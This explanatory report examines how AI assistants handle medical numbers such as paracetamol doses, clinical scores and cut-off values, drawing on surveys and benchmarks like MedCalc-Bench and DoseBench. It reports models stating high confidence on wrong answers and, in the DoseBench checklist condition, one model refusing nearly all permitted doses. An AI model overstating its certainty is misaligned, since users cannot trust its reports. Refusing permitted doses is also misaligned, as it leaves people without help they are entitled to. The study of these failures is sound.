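# Stated Confidence, Tone and User Reliance When AI Assistants Give Medical Numbers

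## Medical numbers, stated confidence and reliance

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are conversational products built on large language models. People ask them about health, and the answers often contain a number that someone may act on, such as how many milligrams to take, how long to wait before taking more, or which blood pressure counts as high. The words around the number can sound more or less certain, and more or less friendly. Researchers study how often these numbers are wrong and by how much, whether the wording gives any clue to the errors, and what people do with the answer.

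*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people, reports that 34% of US adults in June 2026 said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. The purposes most likely to bring up a medical number were learning about treatments, which 22% of adults used chatbots for, and making sense of lab results, which 20% did. Among the users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 5% found it of little or no help. Two other surveys found lower shares. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information in the past year, and West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup, found that one in four had in late 2025. Because the surveys asked different questions at different times, the differences between their results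 do not reliably measure growth.

### A question about acetaminophen

An adult with a headache writes, "I took 1,000 mg of acetaminophen a few hours ago. Can I take more?" Acetaminophen, called paracetamol outside the United States, is an over-the-counter painkiller. Whether the adult can take more depends on the product and on whose rules apply. The table gives three versions of the adult limits. The US figures are label limits that Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected for a benchmark of dosing questions in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, and the British figures come from the NHS page *Paracetamol for adults*.

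| Product or guidance | Single dose | Wait between doses | Maximum in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength, 325 mg tablets | 650 mg | 4–6 hours | 3,250 mg |
| Tylenol Extra Strength, 500 mg caplets | 1,000 mg | 6 hours | 3,000 mg |
| NHS advice, 500 mg tablets | 500 or 1,000 mg | at least 4 hours | 4,000 mg |

Tablet strength is the first thing to check, because the user may have it wrong. Two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets make 1,000 mg, a full single dose. Someone with 325 mg tablets who reports taking "1,000 mg" has probably taken three (975 mg), which is more than the single dose for that product. Packaging can also mislead. ISMP (2024), a medication-safety organisation, described a pack of 325 Extra Strength Tylenol caplets with the count printed just above the strength, so a buyer could easily think each 500 mg caplet contained 325 mg.

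The timing of the last dose also matters. Five hours after it, another 1,000 mg is too early under the Extra Strength label but acceptable under the NHS advice. The daily total needs a separate check. If a user took 1,000 mg at 10 p.m., 4 a.m. and 10 a.m., the label's six-hour interval would be over by 4 p.m., but a fourth dose then would bring the total to 4,000 mg in 18 hours, above the label's limit of 3,000 mg in 24 hours. The next dose has to wait until 10 p.m., when the first one falls outside the 24-hour window.

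Users have no particular reason to mention some of the facts that matter. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns on its consumer page *Acetaminophen* that hundreds of products contain the drug. The general adult ceiling of 4,000 mg a day covers, in the FDA's words, "all medicines you might be taking", including cold and flu remedies. The Tylenol Extra Strength label also carries cautions for people who have liver disease, take the blood thinner warfarin or have three or more alcoholic drinks a day. The NHS adds that adults under 50 kg may need a lower dose. A good answer therefore asks for the missing facts, or at least states the conditions under which it holds.

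Now suppose the user has supplied them: Extra Strength caplets, one dose in the past day, no other medicines, no liver trouble, little alcohol. An assistant could word the same correct answer in any of these ways:

- Flat: "Wait until six hours after your last dose, then take up to 1,000 mg. Take no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours."
- Hedged: "I'm not sure, but I think you should wait until six hours after your last dose, then take up to 1,000 mg. The limit is probably 3,000 mg in 24 hours."
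- Friendly: "Sorry that headache is hanging on! It's great that you're checking first. Wait until six hours after your last dose, then take up to 1,000 mg, and no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. I hope you feel better soon."

All three versions give the same figures. The hedge ("I'm not sure, but") makes the claim less certain. The friendly version is as certain as the flat one but adds warmth, which is language that signals friendliness, empathy and good intent. A model that wrongly gave the interval as four hours instead of six could just as easily use any of the three wordings. A reader who sees only the words can't tell whether the figure is right, unless hedges and errors tend to occur together.

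### The kinds of medical number

The acetaminophen question involves separate limits on the dose, the dosing interval and the daily total. A schedule can meet one limit and break another, as the fourth dose at 4 p.m. does. Anyone who knows the product can look up all three.

An interaction risk describes how likely or how serious the harm is when someone takes two drugs together. For acetaminophen with warfarin, the Tylenol label contains no figure, only the advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. An assistant may still give a percentage or a grade such as "moderate", which the user cannot check against the label.

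A clinical score is calculated from a patient's measurements, so it can be wrong because of the inputs as well as the arithmetic. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of how language models fail at clinical calculations, lists the error of treating 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL. If the substance is creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 134 µmol/L is about 1.5 mg/dL, so the error makes the input nearly 90 times the correct value.

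A medical cut-off value determines whether a person starts a treatment, sees a doctor or does nothing. An error in it is easy to overlook because the recommended action can be sound even when the threshold for taking it is wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such threshold errors separately from dosage errors, with the example of a blood pressure target of 130/80 versus 135/85.

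### Why errors are unequal

Some wrong numbers hardly matter. If an assistant gives 4,000 mg as the daily maximum for Extra Strength Tylenol, its figure is a third above the label's limit but matches the NHS limit for tablets of the same strength. The NHS also says that one extra dose of paracetamol "is unlikely to cause problems", though it still advises anyone who has taken more than the packet allows to call its helpline. A healthy adult who takes the next two caplets an hour early is probably in no danger.

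An extra 1,000 mg of paracetamol a day matters more for some patients. The official UK text for intravenous paracetamol, published by emc, a compendium of medicine information, lowers the daily maximum to 3,000 mg for adults with impaired liver function, chronic alcoholism, chronic malnutrition or dehydration.

A misplaced decimal point can change a dose tenfold. In February 2019 a British pharmacy body circulated the NPA's *Class 4 drug alert* (2019) about a misprint in the leaflet for a paracetamol infusion, which gave the maximum volume for babies of 10 kg or less as 75 ml instead of 7.5 ml. The solution contains 10 mg per ml, so the misprint raised the maximum dose from 75 mg to 750 mg. At that concentration, someone who misreads a dose of 75 mg as 75 ml also gives ten times too much. *Injectable paracetamol in children* (2013), a notice in the drug bulletin Prescrire International, reported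 repeated cases and warned that the liver damage can kill if nobody notices in time to give the antidote.

Doses based on body weight are another source of error. *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections*, a study from Pakistan, includes among its prescribing errors a child with meningitis who received the antibiotic ceftriaxone at 50 mg/kg/day when the right range was 80–100 mg/kg/day. For a 20 kg child, 100 mg/kg/day is 2,000 mg a day. If the "/kg" is dropped, the child gets 100 mg a day, a twentieth of that dose, for an infection that can be fatal. Misreading a daily total in mg as an amount per kilogram has the opposite effect, giving a 20 kg child 20 times the intended dose and a 70 kg adult 70 times.

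Even a tenfold dosing error does not always cause injury. *Medication errors involving intravenous paracetamol in children* (Patient Safety Learning, 2024) summarises a UK study of poisons-service enquiries about children given paracetamol into a vein. The study found that calculation errors were often tenfold and that most of the children had no symptoms. Such errors can also happen without a computer. *Medication errors* (Zakharov, Tomas and Pelclova, 2012) examined 215 errors by health professionals that had led to calls to the Czech poison centre, and found that the wrong dose was the most common kind, at 60.9%. An AI assistant, however, may give the number directly to a person at home, with no pharmacist or nurse in between.

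A count of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to danger. In an example from Farrow and colleagues, an automated grader using the same criteria gave indistinguishable scores to an answer with a safe dose and a copy with the dose a hundred times too high. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, scored factual errors and potential harm separately in 300 answers and found practically no correlation between them (−0.065). The six models were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters each, and other models did the scoring, so the result is weak evidence about leading assistants. There is still reason to score errors and harm separately for models of any size, because an answer can be wrong but contain nothing to act on, or be largely right but include one harmful instruction.

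### Confidence, calibration and reliance

Stated confidence is the certainty an assistant expresses in its answer, either in words ("probably", "definitely") or as a figure ("90% sure"). The model may contain other signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the answer.

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If about nine in ten of the answers it marks "90% sure" are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only six in ten are, it is overconfident. An assistant that attached "70% sure" to every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help users decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Neither measure reflects how serious an error would be. Confidence of 95% may be enough for the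 interval between two headache tablets but far too low for an infant's infusion.

Reliance describes whether a person follows, checks or rejects an assistant's answer. Overreliance means following an incorrect answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. With acetaminophen, the two can be equally dangerous, although people worry more about overreliance. The Tylenol label urges quick medical attention after an overdose even when the person notices no symptoms. If an assistant correctly passes that advice on to someone who has taken far too much but feels fine, and they dismiss it as overcautious, they may lose the hours in which treatment works best.

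Checking the number is often the best response, and for a common painkiller it takes a minute with the packet. Checking an interaction risk or a calculated score may require a pharmacist or a doctor, and not everyone can easily reach one.

### Trust and reliance come apart

Trust is an attitude towards the assistant, while reliance is behaviour. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, take this distinction from earlier research on automation, and KFF's poll shows why it is needed. Of the adults who had used AI for advice on their physical health, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Yet 58% of those users later saw a doctor or other health care provider. Some would have gone anyway, so the figure is not a count of people who checked an answer. People who cannot afford to see a provider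 may also follow an answer that they do not much trust. About one in five people who used AI for health gave being unable to afford a provider as a major reason.

Making users trust assistants less does not necessarily make them better at judging which answers to follow. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about doses, 90 correct and 10 wrong, and a user follows them all. That makes ten cases of overreliance. If a warning frightened the user into rejecting half of the answers without helping them choose which half, they would on average still follow five wrong answers and would reject 45 correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the five avoided errors were and what the user did instead. The warning would succeed if the user rejected or checked the ten wrong answers and followed the rest.

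In an experiment with 500 people, Zhou and colleagues found that detailed information about the risks of language models lowered trust in them for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, compared with a generic disclaimer. It did not make participants more confident in deciding when to rely on an assistant. The experiment measured attitudes rather than actions, so it doesn't show whether the information would have helped anyone handle a wrong dose better.

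### From the model to the action

Several steps lie between having a headache and taking a second dose, and things can go wrong at each. The model produces a number, which may be right, slightly wrong or wrong by a factor of ten. The assistant states that number with some degree of confidence, which may not match the chance of error. The reader then interprets the wording, and different readers may take "probably" to mean different things. Hedges, tone, disclaimers and links to sources also affect whether the reader follows the number, checks it or rejects it. Finally, the reader acts, and the consequences depend on the drug, the size of the error, the person's body and how soon somebody notices.

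Researchers can study the early steps without human subjects, by asking a model thousands of questions and comparing its answers and stated confidence with a reference. The later steps, starting with the reader's interpretation, require experiments or observations with people. A result for one step does not establish what happens at the next. Readers might ignore hedges that an assistant used appropriately, or respond sensibly to hedges that it had placed at random.

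## How errors in calculated medical values are scored

Some medical numbers come from a calculation. Doctors estimate kidney function, for instance, from a blood test and the patient's age, weight and sex. To measure how often a language model gets such values wrong, researchers need many cases with known answers and a rule for how close an answer must be to count as correct. The most widely used public collection of such cases is Khandekar, Jin and colleagues' *MedCalc-Bench* (2024).

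The MedCalc-Bench test set has 1,047 questions. Each gives a patient note, over 500 words long on average, and asks for a single value. The questions cover 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website clinicians use for such calculations. Of these, 36 are equations, which give a quantity or a date, and 19 are scoring rules, which add up points for things like age and symptoms. For most equations, an answer passes if it is within 5% of the reference value, a range called the tolerance band. Scores and dates must match exactly. Only two calculators, with 40 questions between them, convert drug doses, so a MedCalc-Bench result mostly reflects performance on laboratory values, body measurements and risk scores.

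The best model in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4. It got 20.8% of the questions right when it had to answer immediately, 37.9% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a worked example for the same calculator.

### One calculation, three steps

In a case from Krohn-Grimberghe's *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), a model has to calculate creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function that doctors use to reduce the doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys.

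The model must first extract the right values from the note. The patient is a 51-year-old man who weighs 49 kg. The note lists his creatinine as 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit in July 2016 and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department six days later. In MedCalc-Bench, the model must use values from the first admission, so 2.0 is correct.

Next, the model has to recall the formula, which for this question is Cockcroft-Gault: (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

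The remaining arithmetic is (89 × 49) ÷ (72 × 2.0), or 4,361 ÷ 144, which gives 30.28 ml per minute. Any answer from about 28.8 to 31.8 counts as correct.

GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the creatinine value from the outpatient visit. With 1.0 in place of 2.0, the formula gives 60.57, twice the correct result. A doctor who relied on that figure could give the man too much of a drug that his kidneys clear slowly. A mistake in the formula can also be serious. For a woman with the same measurements, leaving out the factor of 0.85 would make the result nearly 18% too high.

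Arithmetic errors vary in size. Krohn-Grimberghe found that GLM-4.7, working without tools, calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. That 0.7% error is harmless unless other errors add to it. In an example from Khandekar and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly set up the calculation of a patient's LDL cholesterol as 215 − 10 − 385 ÷ 5 but gave 142 instead of 128.

Khandekar and colleagues also used GPT-4 to sort its own wrong answers by the earliest step that failed. When the model reasoned without a worked example, 57% of its failures began with the wrong formula or rule, 30% with a wrong value from the note and 13% with an arithmetic error. A manual check of 200 cases found the sorting 89% accurate.

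### Mistakes in the answer key

The reference answers also contain errors. GPT-4 extracted many of the input values, and scripts computed the answers from them. Medical professionals checked the extracted values, but later audits still found many errors.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the benchmark's answers with web search and code. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the note. Three doctors then reviewed 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most, and agreed with the new answer in 74% of them and with the old one in 20%. Those percentages apply only to the most disputed cases. Scoring against the original answers made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less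 accurate than they were.

In March 2026 Krohn-Grimberghe reported more than 20 errors in the programs that compute the reference answers. One misspelled variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score on the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a measure of how ill a patient is overall. Another error was in converting patches of fentanyl, a strong opioid, to an equivalent dose of morphine. The program used a factor of 0.13, where US guidance gives 2.4. A reference dose computed with that factor would be about 18 times too low, so a model that gave the right dose would be marked wrong.

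Krohn-Grimberghe then put the formula or scoring rule into the prompt. On 1,100 questions from a corrected version of the benchmark, this raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V from 51.9% to 81.5%. On a sample of 275 questions, the accuracy of GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. The baseline for GLM-4.6V may be inflated, because the model had access to Python and may have used it for some of the arithmetic.

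To estimate how much better a stronger model could do, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2-Thinking the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong even with the formula and some extra guidance. It solved 140 of them. If it could also solve every question that GLM-4.6V had solved, its accuracy would be 94.7%, or 97.4% after giving credit for 29 questions that were faulty or ambiguous. GPT-5.2-Thinking could search the web and use tools, so this ceiling of roughly 95–97% does not apply to a model working from memory.

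Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that MedCalc-Bench mostly tests memory for formulas and decimal arithmetic, which doctors leave to a calculator. That is a fair objection to using it as a test of clinical reasoning. But someone who asks an assistant about their kidney function is unlikely to paste in the Cockcroft-Gault formula, so the lower score may be the relevant one for them unless the assistant looks the formula up.

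### Right answers from wrong steps

A model can also get a passing answer despite a mistake in its working. *From Scores to Steps* removed 108 faulty questions from MedCalc-Bench and graded the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final result separately, counting an answer as correct only if all four were correct. Under this rule, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

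In one case, a patient has very high blood sugar, which makes measured sodium misleadingly low. The measured sodium was 127 mEq/L and the glucose was 527 mg/dL. The formula in the question adds 0.024 for each unit of glucose above 100, which gives a corrected sodium of 137.2. The model instead multiplied the whole glucose value by 0.016 and added the result to the measured sodium, which gave 135.4. The answer passed because it fell within the tolerance band of 130.4 to 144.1.

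In this patient the difference is under 2 mEq/L, but it would be larger in someone with the same measured sodium and a glucose of 1,000 mg/dL. The correct result would be 148.6, above the normal range of about 135–145, while the model's formula would give 143.0, which is within that range. That answer would also pass, because it is off by 5.6 mEq/L and a 5% tolerance allows more than 7. A 5% tolerance that is strict for one quantity can therefore be far too loose for another.

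Lucky answers account for only part of GPT-4o's 19-point drop, because the new rules also required more precise arithmetic, allowing a difference of only 0.005 in an answer with two decimal places. A language model graded the answers. On a sample of 46, it agreed with medical experts on 78% of the extraction verdicts and 88–98% of the others, though the experts sometimes disagreed with each other too.

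### Calculation tools

Software can supply the formula and do the arithmetic. *From Scores to Steps* tested a system that looks up the formula in a library and has the model write Python code to apply it. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the system made 78% fewer formula errors and 83% fewer arithmetic errors than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Errors in extracting values from notes fell by only 21%, because neither the formula nor the code helps the model pick the right reading.

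In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write one program for each of the 55 calculators, using rules it had retrieved from the web. They ran each program on eight training cases and let GPT-5.5 repair it up to four times. They also trained a much smaller model to read each patient note and pass the values to the right program.

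In October 2026 they reported that this system got 86.73% of the corrected MedCalc-Bench questions right. A small model trained to answer directly, without the programs, got 69.46%. The extraction model found 97.47% of the individual values correctly, but when a calculation needs many values, a single wrong one can make the result wrong.

Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from extraction and 66 from the programs. In one extraction error, the model identified that a patient took the cholesterol drug atorvastatin but did not infer high cholesterol, so his HEART score, which estimates the risk from chest pain, came out as 4 instead of 5. In one program error, the task was to convert 162.935 mg of the steroid hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of dexamethasone. The program searched for the word "cortisone", found it inside "hydrocortisone" and applied the factor for the wrong drug. The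 result was 4.89 mg, 19% below the correct 6.029 mg.

A model's arithmetic error may not recur, but that program would misread every order for oral hydrocortisone until somebody fixed it. However, a pharmacist or programmer can inspect the program and fix the fault for all patients with one correction.

Zhong and colleagues tested new patients but no calculators beyond the existing 55. Medicine has many more, and *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) covers over 700 calculation tasks. But finding the right formula may not be the main obstacle. In *From Scores to Steps*, the retrieval software picked the right formula out of 785 on its first try at least 96% of the time.

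### Nearly perfect scores and tenfold slips

Newer models do far better when the question contains all the measurements. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on the work of hospital physicists, such as calibrating a radiotherapy beam or calculating how thick a shielding wall must be. The prompts supplied the patient and machine data, so the models didn't have to search a long note. But they had no calculator or code, and in the harder questions they had to know which formulas and corrections to apply.

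The tolerance bands range from 0.5% to 2%, much narrower than those in MedCalc-Bench. Nusrat chose them by randomly changing the decimal inputs by up to 0.05% and measuring how much the answer changed. In most cases, the band is the narrowest standard width that covers nearly all of that change plus the rounding of the final answer. The bands therefore allow for rounding but are not based on how large an error a patient could tolerate.

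In October 2026, at least 99% of the answers from each of four models were within tolerance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 99.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol 99.7%. GPT-6 Astra made no errors but answered only half of the questions. The grading program marked nine of the four models' 2,100 answers wrong. Nusrat read all nine and found that four followed a published shielding report on points that the questions misstated or left open.

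The other five were real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 once used the wrong reference temperature, which made one result 0.7% too high, and once left out a correction for distance, which made another 3.0% too high. The remaining three were misplaced decimal points. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a radiation dose of 0.07499 gray instead of 0.7499, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave two doses ten times too high. One tenfold error per 700 answers is a low rate, but all three occurred in the same type of calibration question, so the rate may be quite different for other calculations.

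Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7%, and its errors had a different pattern. It left out the distance correction in 19 of the 20 questions that needed it, which made each result 3.0–6.5% too high. Nusrat points out that a hospital using those results unchecked would give too much radiation in every treatment of that kind. Of the model's 38 wrong answers, 21 were within 5% of the reference. With a tolerance as wide as MedCalc-Bench's, those 21 would have counted as correct and the model would have scored about 97%.

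Even with a narrow band of accepted values, some faulty calculations pass. GPT-6 Luna passed seven of the hardest beam calibration questions, but four of those answers each contained two errors that largely cancelled out.

Large errors are easier to catch afterwards than small ones. Nusrat also planted errors in finished calculations and asked the models to find them. A simple rule that flagged unusually high or low results without doing any calculation caught 37% of the planted errors, but also flagged 5% of the correct results. When GPT-6 Luna could see the working, it caught 93% of the errors that moved the result by more than 20%, but only 64% of those that moved it by less than 5%.

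### What pass or fail leaves out

For the infant infusion from the misprinted leaflet, the maximum dose was 75 mg. An answer of 79.5 mg is 6% too high, and an answer of 750 mg is ten times the maximum, but with a tolerance of 5%, both count as wrong. If one model makes three errors of 6% in 100 questions and another makes three tenfold errors, both score 97%. In MedPhysBench, the four errors by Claude Opus 5.5 (0.7%, 3.0%, 900% and 900%) likewise each counted as one wrong answer.

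The table applies three of the ways a benchmark can measure the size of an error to errors from this section. The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the answer to the reference value. It is 0 for an exact answer, +1 for an answer ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low.

| Value | Reference | Answer | Absolute error | Percentage error | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
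| Corrected sodium | 137.2 mEq/L | 135.4 mEq/L | −1.8 mEq/L | −1.3% | −0.006 |
| LDL cholesterol | 128 mg/dL | 142 mg/dL | +14 mg/dL | +11% | +0.045 |
| Dexamethasone dose | 6.029 mg | 4.89 mg | −1.14 mg | −19% | −0.091 |
| Creatinine clearance | 30.28 ml/min | 60.57 ml/min | +30.29 ml/min | +100% | +0.301 |
| Radiation dose | 0.7499 Gy | 0.07499 Gy | −0.675 Gy | −90% | −1 |
| Radiation dose | 0.6828 Gy | 6.828 Gy | +6.145 Gy | +900% | +1 |

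Absolute error is the easiest measure to interpret for a single quantity, because a doctor knows what an error of 2 mEq/L in sodium means. It is unsuitable for comparing errors across different quantities. An error of 5 mg is trivial in a 1,000 mg dose of paracetamol but would nearly double the dexamethasone dose in the table.

Percentage error solves that problem but treats high and low answers unequally. A positive answer that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but there is no limit for one that is too high. A tenfold underdose counts as a 90% error and a tenfold overdose as a 900% error, so a few overdoses can dominate an average.

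The logarithm gives both errors the same size with opposite signs, which makes it the best of the three for comparing doses across drugs. However, few patients or doctors would know what +0.301 means, so a report should translate it into "twice the correct value". The logarithm also fails when a value is zero or negative. Percentage bands need care with negative values too. *From Scores to Steps* removed about 45 MedCalc-Bench questions with negative answers because their upper and lower limits were reversed, so no answer could pass.

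Ye and colleagues used another symmetrical measure, which divides the difference between two values by the larger of them. Doubling a value and halving it both give 0.5. The measure works well for finding disagreements but barely distinguishes between very large errors, since a tenfold error gives 0.9 and a hundredfold error gives 0.99.

Errors of the same size can cause different amounts of harm. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) puts a dose ten times too high in its most severe category and a dose ten times too low one level below. Clinicians have not reviewed those levels, and for some drugs, such as an antibiotic for meningitis, the low dose could be more harmful. The size and direction of an error are still worth reporting, because judging the harm requires both.

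Few benchmark results include the size and direction of errors. Khandekar and colleagues report accuracy and the type of error. *From Scores to Steps* adds the step at which an answer failed, and Zhong and colleagues separate extraction errors from program errors, but their accuracy figures give a near miss and a tenfold miss the same weight. Ye and colleagues measure the size of errors in the answer key. MedPhysBench gives the most detail. In it, Nusrat lists the nine wrong answers of the top four models with the size and direction of each error, and groups the failures of all 12 models by size. Of the 141 questions that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, got wrong, 19 had answers more than twice the reference value. Nusrat has also released the relative error of each answer, so other researchers can count the large errors.

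## Errors in doses, interactions and cut-off values

A model can add doses correctly, apply the right daily limit and still approve a dangerous dose. In a case from Kousar and colleagues, a Reddit user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered yes because the two doses add up to 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum. It did not check the single dose, which was twice the 1,000 mg an adult may take at one time.

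A calculator benchmark would not catch this mistake, because it tests calculated values and the user wanted a decision. In making that decision, an assistant can either forbid a harmless dose or permit a harmful one.

### Another dose of a painkiller

The paracetamol case comes from DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about whether an adult may take a particular dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen. Kousar and colleagues took 145 questions from Reddit, adapted 77 from public collections of medical questions and wrote the other 8. Two annotators independently classified every question using the US product labels, and agreed on 222. In the final set, 74 questions are marked YES because the dosing rules permit the dose, 114 are marked NO because the rules prohibit it, and 42 are marked AMBIGUOUS because a necessary fact is missing or the question calls for clinical judgement. In one ambiguous question,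 a person had taken 500 mg of paracetamol with little relief and wanted another 500 mg, but did not say when they took the first.

Eight models answered each question five times, and the most common answer counted. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra. The last two ran with their reasoning setting at "none", so they wrote only a sentence or two explaining each decision. They might do better if they could reason through a list of earlier doses first.

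Accuracy ranged from 44.8% for Mistral-7B to 62.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. Answering NO to every question would have scored 49.6%. The models differed far more in their false approval rate, the share of prohibited doses they approved, which ranged from 14.0% for Qwen2.5-14B to 60.5% for Mistral-7B. The table converts the published percentages for four of the models into numbers of questions.

| Model | All correct answers (of 230) | Permitted doses approved (of 74) | Prohibited doses rejected (of 114) | Prohibited doses approved (of 114) | Ambiguous questions recognised (of 42) |
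|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 143 | 57 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 126 | 38 | 55 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 125 | 65 | 56 | 55 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 122 | 16 | 82 | 16 | 24 |

GPT-5.6-terra scored 54.8% and GPT-4o-mini 54.3%, a difference of one correct answer. But GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 prohibited doses, while GPT-4o-mini approved 55. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the false approval rate is 8.7–22.3% for GPT-5.6-terra and 39.1–57.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

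GPT-5.6-terra scored poorly mainly because its answers were cautious. Only 17 of its 104 errors were false approvals. In another 42, it neither approved nor rejected a prohibited dose, either because it chose AMBIGUOUS or because its five answers tied. A person who gets that answer instead of a plain "no" will probably wait or read the packet, so the outcome may be nearly as good, but the accuracy figure counts it the same as a false approval.

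The model also failed to approve 36 doses that the rules permit. Those errors are unlikely to injure anyone, but they needlessly leave people in pain and may lead them to ignore the assistant. The remaining 9 errors were on ambiguous questions. Some of these may also have been approvals, but the false approval rate would not include them because it covers only questions labelled NO.

Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same number of false approvals, but it rejected many more of the prohibited doses and approved only 16 of the 74 permitted ones.

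GPT-5.6-terra was also the most consistent model. On average, 93.6% of its five answers to a question matched the most common one, so when it was wrong, asking again would usually produce the same mistake. Consistency was higher than accuracy for all eight models, by 25 to 40 percentage points.

Some answers count as errors only under certain dosing rules. A model that followed the NHS advice on the wait between doses would approve some doses that DoseBench counts as prohibited. The benchmark also allows no follow-up questions, so it cannot show whether a model that recognises a missing fact would ask for it.

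### Adding a checklist or the label limits

Kousar and colleagues tried adding two things to the prompt. One was a checklist for the model covering the tablet strength, the proposed and earlier doses, the time elapsed, the 24-hour total and any missing information. The other was a sheet of drug facts with the label limits and warnings.

The checklist reduced false approvals in all eight models and made all of them better at recognising ambiguous questions, with a median gain of 25 percentage points. But accuracy fell in four of them, and it fell sharply in GPT-5.4-mini. That model stopped approving prohibited doses and recognised 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions, but it got only 31 of the 188 questions with a definite answer right. Its overall accuracy was 30.9%, lower than the 32.2% it would have scored by answering YES every time.

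This was the safest result in the study if judged only by false approvals, but an assistant that behaved this way would be of little use to someone who had given all the facts and needed to know whether six hours was long enough.

The drug facts had nearly the opposite effect. Every model became more accurate, by a median of 3.7 points, but six became worse at recognising ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6-terra's correct answers rose from 126 to 154, but the number of ambiguous questions it recognised fell from 33 to 28, and it still approved 17 prohibited doses. Perhaps a page of exact limits makes an ambiguous question look answerable.

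With both additions, GPT-5.6-terra got 143 questions right, approved 14 prohibited doses and recognised 32 ambiguous questions. The combination raised accuracy in seven of the eight models and lowered false approvals in seven. It is the best compromise of the three, although all the results depend on one fact sheet.

The gains from the fact sheet are smaller than those in Krohn-Grimberghe's calculator test, where supplying the formula more than doubled the accuracy of GLM-4.7. Acetaminophen limits are easy to find and models often know them already, but applying them to a loosely worded history of doses is harder. Kousar and colleagues also wrote a simple program that extracts doses and times with fixed text patterns and applies the label rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. For most of the questions it couldn't process, it failed to extract the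 timing.

### Stated confidence in DoseBench

Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-5.6-terra averaged 9.2 when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 8.8 and 8.6. Qwen2.5-14B had the widest gap, with averages of 7.9 and 6.6. Every model gave its correct answers higher ratings on average, but a difference of half a point would be of little help to a user who sees one answer with one rating.

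GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected a single dose of 1,500 mg of paracetamol and rated its confidence at 9. It gave the same rating when it wrongly approved 2,000 mg twice a day.

Kousar and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into ten confidence bands, found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The eight models scored between 0.234 (GPT-5.4-mini) and 0.405 (Mistral-7B). GPT-5.6-terra scored 0.346, close to the gap between its stated confidence of roughly 90% and its accuracy of 55%.

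For the five open models, the researchers also measured token probability, the probability that a model assigns to the text it outputs. In a separate prompt, they asked for only a letter (A, B or C) and recorded the probability of the letter chosen. Depending on the model, this probability averaged 86–96% for correct answers and 81–95% for incorrect ones. The calibration errors were 0.331 to 0.450, so these models were badly overconfident by this measure as well. Because the letters came from separate responses, stated confidence and token probability can't be compared directly on the same mistakes.

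### Antibiotics for patients with failing kidneys

A healthy adult can check a product label to find out whether they may take another caplet, but a label is much less help with an antibiotic dose for a child whose kidneys have failed. The child's body clears the drug slowly, a blood-filtering machine removes some of it, and the right dose depends on the machine's settings. Experts may accept a range of doses.

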